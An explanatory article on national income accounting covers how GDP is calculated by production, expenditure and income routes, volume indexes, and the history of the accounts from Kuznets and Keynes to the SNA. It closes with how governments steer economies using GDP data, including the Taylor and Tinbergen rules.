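# National income accounting: how GDP made economies visible to governments, what it misses, and whether AI production will escape it

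## What do national accounts record, and how is GDP calculated?

National accounts are the linked tables in which a country's statistical office records production, income, spending and wealth. Their best-known figure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services produced within a country in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Most countries compile their accounts using the same international rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA). In June 2025, the UN Economic and Social Council adopted *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), a resolution on the latest edition, SNA 2025. According to the United Nations, the new edition keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition.

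The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Commerce Department, compiles the national accounts of the United States. BEA (2026) divides them into three sets. The national income and product accounts cover output, income, spending and saving. The industry accounts show what each industry makes and what it buys from the others. The fixed assets accounts track the stock of buildings, equipment and software. GDP is one of thousands of lines in these accounts. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, the draft opening chapter of SNA 2025, says that computing such totals "has long ceased to be the primary purpose" of compiling accounts. Analysts also want to see how households, companies and governments deal with one another.

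### Value added and the three routes to GDP

Adding up every sale in a country would count many things more than once. Suppose a farm grows grain without buying anything and sells it to a mill for 100. The mill sells flour to a bakery for 160, and the bakery sells bread to households for 250. Sales total 510, but the final output is 250 worth of bread, whose price already includes the cost of the grain and flour.

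Measuring value added avoids double counting. Value added is the value of a producer's output minus its intermediate inputs, which are the goods and services it bought from others and used up in production.

| Producer | Sales | Intermediate inputs | Value added | Wages | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Mill | 160 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Bakery | 250 | 160 | 90 | 65 | 25 |
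| Total | 510 | 260 | 250 | 160 | 90 |

The production approach to GDP adds up each producer's value added, which gives 100 + 60 + 90 = 250. The expenditure approach adds up spending by final users, which here is the 250 that households paid for bread. The income approach adds up what people earned from production, which is 160 in wages plus 90 in profits, or 250. The table's split between wages and profits is arbitrary, but any other split would give the same total because profit is whatever remains after a producer has paid suppliers and staff. The three totals are equal by definition, and they stay the same when firms reorganise. If the mill bought the bakery, total sales would drop from 510 to 350 because the mill would no longer sell flour to a separate firm, but value added would still be 250.

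Real accounts need a few more entries, mainly for taxes and subsidies on products. The three totals rarely match at first because they come from different surveys and tax records. BEA adjusts the production and expenditure figures so that they agree. It publishes the income total separately, as gross domestic income, and lists the remaining gap as a "statistical discrepancy".

### The expenditure formula and its minus sign

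Textbooks write the expenditure approach as

$$GDP = C + I + G + X - M$$

where C is household consumption, I is private investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. G leaves out pensions and benefits, which move income from one person to another without buying any output. The recipients' own spending appears in C.

The GDP formula subtracts imports because C, I and G already include them. Statisticians measure those terms by what buyers spent, wherever the goods came from. If a household buys an imported loaf for 10, C and M both rise by 10 and GDP does not change. Many readers mistakenly take the minus sign to mean that buying from abroad reduces production at home.

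The formula follows from an identity that the United Nations puts at the base of the whole system: everything a country produces or imports must go somewhere. Leaving taxes on products aside,

$$\text{output} + M = \text{intermediate inputs} + C + I + G + X$$

Moving imports to the right-hand side and intermediate inputs to the left gives

$$\text{output} - \text{intermediate inputs} = C + I + G + X - M$$

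and the left-hand side is total value added. If the farm and the mill in the example closed and the bakery imported its flour for 160, C would still be 250, M would be 160 and GDP would be 90, exactly the bakery's value added. GDP is lower in that case because two domestic producers have stopped producing.

"Domestic" refers to where production happens. *Chapter 2* (2019) of BEA's handbook on the accounts gives the example of an assembly plant in the United States owned by a Japanese car company. American GDP includes the plant's whole contribution. Gross national product, the older headline measure, counts production by a country's residents instead, so it includes only the part of the plant's output attributable to American labour and property. It excludes the profits that go to Japan, which GDP includes.

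### Intermediate and final use, stocks and flows, gross and net

Whether a purchase is intermediate or final depends on who buys the product and how they use it. Flour is an intermediate input when a bakery buys it and final consumption when a household does. Equipment that a business uses in production for more than about a year, such as the bakery's oven, counts as fixed investment, which is a final use. Flour still in the mill's store on 31 December counts as investment in inventories, so that its production is recorded in the year it took place.

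The line between intermediate inputs and investment has a large effect on GDP. Suppose the bakery spends 20 on something that the accounts class as an intermediate input, and statisticians later reclassify it as a lasting asset. Value added and investment each rise by 20, though no one has done anything differently. Many cases are borderline. Ordinary repairs to a machine are intermediate, while a major improvement to it is investment. Training that an employer pays for is intermediate, on the argument that only the trainee can acquire the skill, so learning is not production.

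GDP is a flow, meaning an amount per period, like the value of the bread a bakery sells over a year. The value of the bakery's oven on a given day is a stock. National accounts record both, and a set of intermediate tables accounts for every difference between one year's closing balance sheet and the next: saving and investment, transfers of assets, changes in the prices of things people already own, and events such as earthquakes. If the bakery's building doubles in price, its owners are richer, but GDP does not change because the price rise produced nothing. BEA excludes capital gains from its income measures for the same reason.

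GDP is "gross" because it does not subtract the wear on equipment. If the bakery's oven loses 10 in value during the year, net value added in the example is 240 rather than 250. The net figure is the better measure in principle, since an economy that consumed all 250 would be running down its capital. For net measures, SNA 2025 also deducts the depletion of natural resources, such as extracted oil. But depreciation is hard to estimate, and economists and governments have used gross figures for decades. The United Nations calls net measures conceptually superior and encourages countries to publish them alongside GDP.

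### Supply and use tables

Behind the totals lies a pair of large grids. The supply table lists products down the side and shows how much of each came from every domestic industry and from imports. The use table shows where the same products went. For the bread economy, the use table looks like this:

| | Farm | Mill | Bakery | Households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
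| Flour | 0 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Bread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Value added | 100 | 60 | 90 | | 250 |
| Output | 100 | 160 | 250 | | 510 |

Each row of the grid shows who buys a product, and each column shows how an industry's output divides into purchases from others and its own value added. The most detailed American industry statistics cover more than 400 industries and groupings. The first draft of such a grid never balances. For example, surveys might show that bakeries bought flour worth 170 in a year when mills sold them flour worth 160. BEA resolves such conflicts partly with an algorithm that repeatedly rescales the entries until every row and column meets its total. When nobody has asked a product's buyers what they spent, compilers can similarly start from the known supply and allocate it among the likely users.

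### The production boundary and imputation

The production boundary determines which activities the accounts count as production. Under the SNA, production is an activity in which a household, company, government body or other unit takes responsibility for turning labour, capital and purchased goods and services into output that one unit could supply to another. Fish farming qualifies, but the growth of wild fish in international waters does not, because no one manages it. Eating, sleeping and exercising do not qualify either, because a person cannot delegate them. *SNA Chapters* (2024), a set of SNA 2025 chapters circulated by the UK Statistics Authority, gives the example that paying someone else to exercise does not keep a person fit.

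The SNA applies a narrower definition of production to households. It counts goods that people make for themselves, including home-grown vegetables, gathered firewood and electricity from rooftop solar panels, but excludes most services they perform for their own household, such as cooking, cleaning and child care, mainly because these have little contact with markets. The two exceptions are the work of paid domestic staff and the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves.

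Published GDP figures can omit production that falls inside the boundary. The SNA includes illegal production, such as drug manufacture, if it has willing buyers. BEA accepts this principle but leaves illegal activity out of American GDP because it has no data on such activity.

When an activity is inside the boundary but has no market price, statisticians estimate its value. This estimate is called an imputation, and the largest in the American accounts is for owner-occupied housing. BEA treats homeowners as businesses that rent their houses to themselves, and values the service at the rent a tenant would have paid. Without the imputation, if two neighbours who owned identical houses swapped homes and each paid the other 1,000 a month in rent, GDP would rise by 24,000 a year, though both families would live exactly as well as before. Comparisons between countries would also be distorted,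 because home ownership rates vary widely. The United Nations adds that the shelter is real and only its value is an estimate. Statisticians also impute a value for the services banks provide with "free" accounts. BEA measures what depositors pay for these services by the interest they give up by not holding safe government securities instead.

Governments provide services such as courts, policing and state schooling free or at prices too low to indicate their value. National accounts therefore value these services at the cost of providing them, which is the sum of pay, purchases, and wear on buildings and equipment. If a state school teaches the same pupils equally well with a smaller payroll, its recorded output falls in money terms. If a private firm made the same saving and kept its prices the same, its recorded output would not change and its profit would rise.

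### Nominal and real values

Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it can rise when only prices have changed. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes to show the change in quantity, which national accountants prefer to call volume because it should also reflect improvements in quality. To measure volume, they divide spending by a price index called the deflator. If spending on a product rises by 13.4 per cent and its price rises by 5 per cent, volume has grown by 8 per cent, because 1.134 ÷ 1.05 = 1.08.

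With more than one product there is a choice to make, because loaves and calculators do not add up until someone weights them by price, and relative prices change. Write p for price and q for quantity, with the subscript 0 for the earlier year and 1 for the later one. A Laspeyres volume index values both years' quantities at the earlier prices, and a Paasche index values them at the later prices:

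$$L_Q = \frac{\sum p_0 q_1}{\sum p_0 q_0} \qquad P_Q = \frac{\sum p_1 q_1}{\sum p_1 q_0}$$

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

$$F_Q = \sqrt{L_Q \times P_Q}$$

Suppose an economy produces only bread and calculators. The price and quantity of bread stay the same, but calculators halve in price and people buy three times as many.

| | Price, year 0 | Quantity, year 0 | Price, year 1 | Quantity, year 1 |
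|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Calculators | 10 | 10 | 5 | 30 |

Nominal spending rises by 25 per cent, from 200 to 250. At year 0 prices, the volume of output rises from 200 to 400, so the Laspeyres index is 2.00. At year 1 prices, it rises from 150 to 250, so the Paasche index is 1.67. The Fisher index is 1.83. The same data therefore give real growth of 100, 67 or 83 per cent, depending on the index. The example exaggerates the gap, but the Laspeyres index is typically higher than the Paasche because buyers shift towards products that have become cheaper, and the earlier prices give those fast-growing products more weight.

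The argument for the Fisher index, a compromise between the other two, is that neither set of prices is a better choice than the other. Unlike the other two, a Fisher price index multiplied by its matching volume index gives exactly the change in spending, here 0.685 × 1.826 = 1.25. The Laspeyres pair gives 0.75 × 2.00 = 1.50 instead, so a compiler who wants a Laspeyres volume index has to deflate with a Paasche price index.

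Old prices distort measured growth more the longer they stay in use. If calculator sales double again in year 2, to 60, and both prices stay at their year 1 levels, output grows by 75 per cent at year 0 prices but by 60 per cent at year 1 prices. Chaining deals with this by measuring each year's growth with recent prices and multiplying the yearly results together. BEA moved to chained Fisher indexes in 1996, and Landefeld and Parker, writing in the agency's journal, said that the change removed a major source of bias in the old fixed-weight measures. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also prefers Fisher indexes but accepts chained Laspeyres volumes as an alternative. The drawback of chaining is that real consumption, real investment and the other chained components no longer add up to real GDP.

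### Production, welfare and steering

GDP was designed to measure production, not welfare. The United Nations notes that people read it as a direct measure of well-being even though compilers routinely warn against doing so. The 2008 edition of the SNA gives the example of an unusually hard winter with an influenza epidemic. Households buy more fuel and medicine, so production may well rise, but most people would still say the year was worse than the one before.

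Statisticians compile satellite accounts for questions that GDP handles badly. These supplementary tables regroup or extend the national accounts for one subject without changing GDP itself. *Chapter 1* (2022) of BEA's handbook cites the agency's accounts for travel and tourism, an activity spread across airlines, hotels, restaurants and other industries. SNA 2025 distinguishes thematic accounts, which keep the standard concepts and rearrange the numbers, from extended accounts, which may change the boundaries of what is counted, for instance to include unpaid household work. Methods that work well in such accounts sometimes enter the main system later.

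Governments use the national accounts for macroeconomic steering, which means influencing total output, employment and prices through taxes, public spending and interest rates. Two ideas from outside economics help describe what steering requires. The first is legibility, which the political scientist James C. Scott described in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) as the degree to which a society has been put into standard categories that a government can read and act on, such as permanent surnames and land registers. The second is observability, from control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and other systems. A system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from the available measurements. One gauge on an outflow pipe may be enough to infer the level of a single tank, but if two tanks drain into the same pipe, the gauge alone may not show how full each one is.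 The SNA's categories make firms and households legible, and the accounts supply the readings from which officials try to infer the state of the economy. In the United States, the White House and Congress use those readings when setting taxes and spending, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, uses them when setting interest rates.

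## How did governments come to measure whole economies?

When the Great Depression began, the United States government published no regular figure for the country's total income. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, policymakers had little more than share price indices, counts of loaded railway freight cars and industrial production figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked employment and payrolls, but only in some industries. Commerce Department officials collected such numbers in a monthly digest, the *Survey of Current Business*, which Herbert Hoover had founded in 1921 as commerce secretary. Its main purpose, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *The Origins of the Survey of Current Business* (2020), was to help businesses make better decisions about output and investment.

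A drop in freight loadings showed that the railways were carrying less, but not how much income the country had lost or whether wage earners or bondholders had lost it. Some economists outside government had tried to estimate national income. The most comprehensive estimates came from Willford King at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private institute in New York. But when senators discussed the subject in 1931, King's figures stopped at 1929, as Kane (2012) notes in *Measures and Motivations*, a history of the early American accounts.

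### Kuznets's report to the Senate

In June 1932 the Senate passed a resolution by Robert La Follette of Wisconsin requiring the Commerce Department to estimate national income for 1929 to 1931. La Follette believed that higher federal spending was a key to ending the Depression, but according to BEA's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), deciding where to spend the money required more information than anyone was collecting. *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy* (Fogel et al., 2013) reports that nobody in the department knew how to construct such estimates, so it borrowed NBER's specialist, Simon Kuznets. Kuznets started in January 1933 with a small team that included a former student, Robert Nathan. They finished within a year and added figures for 1932.

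The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) contains two totals. "National income produced" is the market value of all goods and services, minus the materials and equipment used up in making them. "National income paid out" is what individuals received in wages, salaries, interest, dividends and business owners' drawings. The difference is business savings, which are negative when businesses pay out more income than they produce.

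Kuznets's team built the totals industry by industry, adding up each type of payment. They drew on censuses of farming, mining and manufacturing, on special tabulations of company tax returns, and on the accounts that railways filed with their regulator. They sent questionnaires to doctors, dentists, engineers and accountants. Some gaps remained, such as how much farmers withdrew from their farms to live on, which the team assumed was equal to a wage. The report describes its total as "an amalgam of accurate and approximate estimates" and advises readers not to make much of small changes.

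The changes were not small. Kuznets (1934), in *National Income, 1929-1932*, a summary published that June, gave these figures:

| Billions of dollars | 1929 | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income paid out | 81.1 | 75.4 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Business savings | 1.9 | −5.1 | −8.6 | −9.5 |
| Income produced | 83.0 | 70.3 | 54.6 | 39.4 |

Income paid out fell by 40 per cent in three years and income produced by 53 per cent. King's annual series covered only one earlier slump, that of 1920–21, when the fall was 14.4 per cent. Part of the decline came from falling prices. Kuznets had no adequate price index, but he roughly estimated that the volume of income produced had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent. The breakdown by type of payment was also new. In a group of basic industries including mining, manufacturing and construction, wages fell by 60 per cent and salaries by 41 per cent. Interest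 payments across the country fell by only about 3 per cent, because debts did not shrink along with incomes.

Kuznets also warned in the report that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Judging welfare also requires knowing how income was distributed, and how intense and unpleasant the work of earning it was. Market prices depend on distribution too, since a rich upper class will bid up the price of personal services. He also criticised people who called government salaries a "burden" on national income. Any payment for a service adds as much to the total as it takes from someone else, so the complaint makes sense only if officials do nothing useful in return.

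Besides housework, Kuznets left out the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which he estimated at $2.7 billion in 1930, not counting farmhouses. He also excluded bootlegging and other illegal earnings, because he thought the law was the best available evidence of what society considered a service. The SNA now includes both the rental value of owner-occupied homes and illegal earnings.

### Keynes and the inflationary gap

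The Senate had wanted to know how much income the country had lost, but war planners needed to know how much output a government could take for its armed forces and how taking that much would affect prices. Keynes (1940) worked this out for Britain with a few lines of arithmetic in *How to Pay for the War*, a short book for the general public.

Keynes started from national output of £4,850 million in the year to March 1939. Household consumption took £3,710 million, government services £850 million and private investment £290 million. He supposed that fuller employment and longer hours could add £825 million. Other resources could come from postponing investment and repairs, selling foreign assets or borrowing abroad.

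| | £ million a year, at pre-war prices |
|---|---|
| Extra output | 825 |
| Investment and upkeep diverted to the war | 450 |
| Foreign assets sold and borrowing abroad | 350 |
| Total extra resources | 1,625 |
| Extra government spending | 1,850 |
| Cut needed in household consumption | 225 |

People who produced the extra £825 million of output would also earn an extra £825 million. Households would therefore have £825 million more to spend and £225 million less to buy:

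$$825 + 225 = 1{,}050$$

If they tried to spend all of the new income, there would be £4,535 million of spending on goods worth £3,485 million at existing prices, and prices would have to rise by about 30 per cent. Economists soon called this excess spending the inflationary gap.

Keynes expected people to save £400 million a year voluntarily instead of spending it. About £300 million of that only matched the saving that had paid for private investment before the war, so the gap shrank by just £100 million, to £950 million. He proposed to raise about £500 million of it in taxes and the rest through "deferred pay", part of people's earnings that the government would hold back and release after the war. The rich could not have covered the whole gap, because taking all income above £500 a year would have raised £625 million, about two-thirds of what was needed.

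Keynes wrote *How to Pay for the War* in a hurry and made errors. One chapter puts the cut in consumption at £225 million and the next puts it at £175 million. The data were a more serious weakness. Keynes complained that every British government since the previous war had treated the collection of economic facts as a waste of money. According to the book's appendix, he relied on estimates that the economist Colin Clark had made privately, which Erwin Rothbarth, a statistician at Cambridge, updated.

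Official figures followed in April 1941, when the British government published a white paper on war finance with its budget. James Meade and Richard Stone had designed its accounts, which set the nation's income against its expenditure, and households' income against their spending, taxes and saving. Because each account had to balance, compilers could check estimates from different sources against each other, or work out a missing item as the remainder. The Chancellor's budget raised income tax steeply and included a modest version of Keynes's deferred pay, called post-war credits.

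### The production targets of 1942

American economists had meanwhile begun to use national income estimates to plan production. In 1940 Nathan, by then at the National Defense Advisory Commission, estimated how much the United States would produce at full employment. His team calculated that the military would absorb 45 per cent of that output and worked out when steel, aluminium and copper would run short. The government used the analysis to plan stockpiles and new plants.

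In January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt announced targets of 60,000 planes, 45,000 tanks and 6 million tons of shipping for that year. For 1943 he wanted 125,000 planes, 75,000 tanks and 10 million tons. Senior officers defended the military programme, but civilian economists thought it impossible. The dispute went to the Planning Committee of the War Production Board, the agency in charge of converting industry to war production. Nathan chaired the committee and Kuznets was its chief economist.

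Kuznets argued in a secret memorandum that excessive targets would reduce the number of usable weapons, because factories could not expand the output of every component at the same rate. If one plant made 100 tank hulls while another could make only 60 sets of tracks, the army would have 60 tanks and 40 useless hulls, and the steel in those hulls would be unavailable for other uses. The administration sided with the economists, and planners in the armed services eventually accepted lower targets. Fogel and colleagues call this use of national income accounting the economists' most important contribution to victory. Their account draws heavily on Nathan's recollections, and no one can know what the original programme would have produced. But the argument about mismatched components does not depend on his memory, and it shows why planners needed a measure of total output as well as a list of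 factories.

The total that analysts used was changing from national income to gross national product (GNP). Many had been subtracting planned defence spending from national income to see what would remain for the rest of the economy. This left $81 billion for 1941 (94 − 13) and $54 billion for 1943 (110 − 56), a cut of one-third. Milton Gilbert, who now ran the national income work at Commerce, pointed out that the two figures in each subtraction were measured differently. The price of a tank covered the manufacturer's taxes and the wear on its machines, while national income left both out. Gilbert preferred GNP, which included both and came to $119.5 billion for 1941. If GNP had exceeded national income by the same amount in 1943, the $27 billion cut would have been about a quarter of non-war output instead of a third.

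GNP also came with a breakdown by type of spending, which made the programme look even more bearable. As Kane reports, Gilbert's office estimated that 42 per cent of the war output needed in 1943 could come from higher employment, longer hours and better productivity. Another 48 per cent would come from cuts to private investment and durable goods such as cars. Only about 10 per cent would have to come from other consumer spending and civilian government.

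### Kuznets against Gilbert

Kuznets objected to GNP because it treated everything a government bought as final output. He thought a statistician could not identify final output without first deciding what production was for. Kuznets wrote that in peacetime its purpose was to supply consumers: "production is for man, not man for production". By that test, many government activities are intermediate inputs, like the bakery's flour. For instance, commercial legislation helps firms operate, and its value is already in the price of what they sell. Kuznets took the same view of "regrettable necessities", such as defence and the commuting that people pay for only because of how they earn a living.

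War made it urgent to decide whether weapons count as final output. Kuznets (1945), in *Treatment of War Output*, considered the argument that they do because citizens, acting through their government, have chosen to buy them. He replied that the same reasoning would make steel ingots final, since steelmakers also work, ultimately, at consumers' request. As an alternative, he tested treating weapons as capital, a stock of security that a country builds up in one war and uses up by the next. He assumed a 30-year cycle, from 1939 to 1968, with total war output of $349 billion at 1939 prices. The country would then use up $349 billion ÷ 30, or about $11.6 billion, each year. War output in 1943 was $50.2 billion at 1939 prices, so the net addition was $38.6 billion, or $62.5 billion at 1943 prices. In a peaceful year with military output of $6 billion, the entry would be minus $5.6 billion, and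 the entries would sum to zero over the whole cycle.

The table below uses Kuznets's figures. The last line counts all war output, as Gilbert's rule requires, but the rest of the calculation is the same.

| Net product, billions of dollars at current prices | 1939 | 1941 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods and civilian investment only | 70.8 | 90.7 | 87.6 |
| With war output as capital, 30-year cycle | 60.6 | 88.5 | 150.1 |
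| With all war output as final | 72.2 | 103.5 | 168.9 |

Before adjusting for inflation, the same economy shrank by 3 per cent, grew by 70 per cent or grew by 63 per cent between 1941 and 1943, depending on how it was measured. Better data could not settle which figure was right.

Gilbert preferred a rule that did not depend on the purpose of a purchase. Everything that households and governments bought was final, as were buildings and equipment bought by businesses, while materials that businesses used up were intermediate. His colleague George Jaszi argued that no one could separate government services to firms from government services to individuals. A road carries both lorries and families on holiday, and statisticians would have to invent any division of its cost between them. Removing regrettable necessities would require even bolder judgements about how people would have lived in a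 different society. Gilbert also thought that Kuznets's approach would replace observed transactions with large imputations and so hide the flows of spending, tax and saving that officials needed to see.

The two sides debated this in print in 1948, after Commerce had already adopted Gilbert's approach. *The History of the United States National Income and Product Accounts* (Carson 1975) places the change from a single total to a full set of accounts between 1932 and 1947. The first complete set appeared in July 1947 with 48 tables, according to *National Income and Product Accounts of the United States, 1929–97*.

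Gilbert had the stronger practical case. Kuznets admitted that his own test was subjective and suggested publishing several versions of the total, which would have been an awkward basis for a budget. But he was right that the purchaser rule also rests on a judgement. If a government hires a thousand clerks who would otherwise be unemployed, GDP rises by their pay, whatever work they do. Kuznets called this a tautology, because higher public spending would register as growth whether or not anyone benefited. The rule suited governments that wanted to manage total demand, because it counted their own purchases as a direct addition to that demand. It also means GDP can rise during a war while people consume less.

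Later statisticians adopted part of Kuznets's programme while keeping Gilbert's rule. From 1958 the Commerce Department published more detail on what government spending was for. The 2008 SNA classed weapons systems as fixed capital, which is similar to what Kuznets proposed in 1945. His version would have lowered the total in peacetime as military capital wore out, but GDP is a gross measure and doesn't subtract this wear.

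### From wartime accounts to a world standard

Stone took the British method abroad. He chaired a League of Nations group on national income statistics that met at Princeton in 1945, and the United Nations published his memorandum on the subject in 1947. The Marshall Plan then gave European governments a reason to adopt common definitions. Congress allocated $12.4 billion in aid over four years from 1948, and the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which administered it, needed comparable figures from each country. Stone directed a research unit in Cambridge that drew up a standard system for the OEEC. Gilbert left Washington to run the organisation's national accounts from 1950 to 1961.

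Kuznets had ruled out a universal method, according to Columbia University Press's *"National Income" in the Encyclopaedia of the Social Sciences*, because families still did much of the production in most of the world, and in ways that varied by region. The UN went ahead anyway, and Stone chaired the experts who wrote the first System of National Accounts, published in 1953 with six accounts and twelve supporting tables. The 1968 edition, also largely his work, added tables showing what industries buy from one another. The 1993 edition, a joint project of the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission, integrated balance sheets with the other accounts. The 2008 edition widened the range of assets, and SNA 2025 followed.

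For most of this period the Soviet Union and its allies instead measured net material product, which counted goods and the services that moved or sold them, such as freight transport and trade. It left out most other services, including education, health care, public administration and defence. The distinction came from Marx and, before him, Adam Smith, who had separated productive from unproductive labour. If the bread economy described earlier also had a school whose teachers earned 50, its GDP would be 300 but its material product only 250, ignoring depreciation. Soviet accounts treated the teachers' pay as a redistribution of income that farmers, millers and bakers had created.

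Planners who set targets for tonnes of steel and grain could work with material product, but outsiders could not compare it with GDP. The American economist Abram Bergson, and later the CIA, re-estimated Soviet output using Western definitions. The UN maintained both systems for two decades. Countries stopped using material product when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and China completed its change to GDP in 1993.

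### Did the accounts create "the economy"?

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Fixing the Economy* (1998) and *Rule of Experts* (2002) that "the economy" is a product of the mid-twentieth century. People had long used the word "economy" for thrift or good management. According to Mitchell, economists and officials began only in the 1930s to speak of *the* economy as a self-contained whole within national borders, with a size and a growth rate, and national accountants helped create that object by deciding what belonged to it. Zachary Karabell, who wrote a history of economic indicators, similarly said in a 2014 radio interview on KNKX that the economy "was invented because of the Great Depression", when people could see misery around them but had no way to grasp its extent.

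People were adding up national income long before GDP existed. In the 1660s the English physician and surveyor William Petty put the yearly spending of England and Wales at £40 million, by multiplying 6 million people by £6 13s 4d each. He estimated that land and other property yielded £15 million and attributed the remaining £25 million to labour. He wanted to show that the Crown could pay for war by taxing labour as well as land. In the 1690s Gregory King, a herald and statistician, estimated England's income in 1688 at about £43.5 million, using a table of families from lords to vagrants. King also had government finance in mind, and he compared England's resources with those of its enemy, France, and its ally, Holland.

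Petty's and King's estimates rule out the strongest reading of Mitchell's thesis, that no one had conceived of total national income before the 1930s. They are weaker evidence against the claim that governments only later came to treat the economy as something to govern. Both men worked alone from a few tax records and much guesswork. No office updated their figures, and King's manuscript was not published in full until 1802. Even Clark, whose estimates for the 1920s and 1930s were far better, lacked the data that only a government could collect. Governments before the Second World War did not use total output to set their budgets.

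Rockoff traces American economic statistics to bitter disputes, from the late nineteenth century onwards, over whether workers were getting their share of growth. These disputes began before any official had measured national income. Private researchers made the first estimates, and the federal government had taken over the work by the end of the Second World War.

The disputes over what to count as production support Mitchell better than the chronology does. American accounts treated teachers as producers, while Soviet accounts treated them as recipients of other people's product. Kuznets and Gilbert disagreed about whether a bomber was output. In each case, a decision about categories changed how large the economy was and how fast it seemed to grow, without changing the number of teachers or bombers. But the collapse after 1929 put about a quarter of the American labour force out of work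 before Kuznets had begun to measure it.

Having national income estimates did not make governments act on them. The Commerce Department published the estimates throughout Roosevelt's first two terms, and other agencies used them. Yet fiscal policy did little for the recovery, because state and local surpluses offset federal deficits. The economist E. Cary Brown, quoted by Fogel and colleagues, wrote that it failed "not because it did not work, but because it was not tried".

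## How do governments steer with the accounts, and how accurate must they be?

The Employment Act of 1946 committed the federal government to promoting "maximum employment, production, and purchasing power" and created a Council of Economic Advisers to tell the president how close the country was to that goal. War planners had used national income estimates to settle a few large questions, but peacetime officials needed new figures every quarter and a routine for using them to make decisions.

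### The steering loop

The routine has five steps, which repeat:

1. Statisticians measure output and prices. BEA publishes its first estimate of GDP about four weeks after a quarter ends.
2. Economists estimate potential output, which is what the economy could produce without raising inflation. The difference between actual and potential output is the output gap. If GDP is 980 and potential output is 1,000, the gap is −20, or −2 per cent.
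3. Officials change taxes, public spending or interest rates. If each 1 of extra public spending raises GDP by 1.25, closing the gap takes 16 of spending.
4. Officials wait for households and firms to respond. A change in interest rates usually takes a year or more to have its full effect on prices.
5. Statisticians measure again, and officials adjust.

Nobody can observe potential output, so economists infer it from the size of the workforce, the stock of equipment and the trend in productivity. All three can change without warning.

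Part of a government's response to a recession needs no GDP figure. People pay less tax and more of them claim unemployment benefit, so the government supports spending before any official knows that the recession has begun.

### Tinbergen's rule and the Taylor rule

In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist who built one of the first mathematical models of a national economy, set out the rule that a government must have at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets.

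Suppose a government wants output to rise by 1 per cent and prices to stay where they are. Extra public spending worth 1 per cent of GDP raises output by 1 per cent but also raises prices by 0.5 per cent, so spending alone cannot do it. Cutting the sales tax by one point raises output by 0.5 per cent and lowers prices by 1 per cent. With g for the extra spending and t for the tax cut, the government needs

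$$g + 0.5t = 1 \qquad 0.5g - t = 0$$

which gives g = 0.8 and t = 0.4. The instruments have to be independent as well as numerous. If the tax cut raised output and prices in the same two-to-one ratio as spending does, no combination of the two would work.

A central bank has one main instrument, a short-term interest rate, so it usually has to compromise between steady prices and steady output. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for that compromise:

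$$r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p - 2) + 2$$

Here r is the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers, and p is inflation over the previous four quarters. The percentage by which real GDP is above or below its trend is y, which serves as the output gap. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target, and the 2 at the end is the interest rate after inflation that Taylor assumed for normal times. When inflation is 2 per cent and output is on trend, the formula gives 4 per cent. If inflation is 4 per cent and output is 1 per cent below trend, it gives

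$$4 - 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 6.5$$

Two extra points of inflation add three points to the interest rate, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after inflation.

Taylor chose round numbers to make the formula easy to discuss, and he did not want central bankers to follow it mechanically. Even so, it closely matched what the Federal Reserve did from 1987 to 1992, apart from a period after the 1987 stock market crash. Under the formula, an error of one percentage point in measuring inflation changes the interest rate by 1.5 points, and the same error in the output gap changes it by half a point.

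### Figures that bind in law

A central bank can ignore a GDP figure it doubts, but European law gives governments less choice. The EU budget's largest source of revenue is a payment from each member, set at the same percentage of its gross national income (GNI), the modern name for GNP. In October 2014 the European Commission asked the United Kingdom for an extra €2.1 billion, mainly because statisticians had revised British GNI for earlier years up by more than most other members' GNI. The British government objected to the deadline and won permission to pay in instalments.

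The EU treaties also set reference values of 3 per cent of GDP for government deficits and 60 per cent for government debt. A country with a deficit of 31 and GDP of 1,000 is over the deficit limit, at 3.1 per cent. If its statisticians later find another 40 of GDP, the ratio drops to 2.98 per cent without any change in taxes or spending. The deficit figure can be wrong by much more. Greece had forecast a 2009 deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP. A new government raised the estimate to 12.5 per cent that October, and a year later Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the figure at 15.4 per cent. By then Greece could no longer borrow at affordable rates and had needed a rescue loan.

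Small errors in GDP do limited harm when a central bank sets interest rates, because it can move rates in quarter-point steps and reverse them. They matter more when a law sets a threshold based on GDP, because a small error can determine whether a government is found to have breached it.

### What officials can infer about a sector nobody measures

Tinbergen's rule assumes that the government already knows where the economy stands. Control theory addresses the case where it knows only in part. Suppose an economy has a formal sector, which files tax returns, and a cash sector, which statisticians cannot see. Let F and H be the amounts by which formal and cash output are above or below normal, and suppose that from one quarter to the next

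$$F_{t+1} = 0.5F_t + bH_t \qquad H_{t+1} = 0.9H_t$$

The number b measures how much the cash sector affects the formal one, for example when people spend some of their cash earnings in ordinary shops. Statisticians publish only F.

If b is 0.2 and F goes from 10 to 9, officials can work out H. The formal sector would have fallen from 10 to 5 on its own, so the other 4 must have come from the cash sector, which means H was 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20. But if b is zero, F falls from 10 to 5 whether the cash sector is booming or collapsing, so officials can't work out H however much formal data they collect. An engineer would call such an economy unobservable. Officials also need to know b, and they can learn it only from a period or place in which someone measured both sectors.

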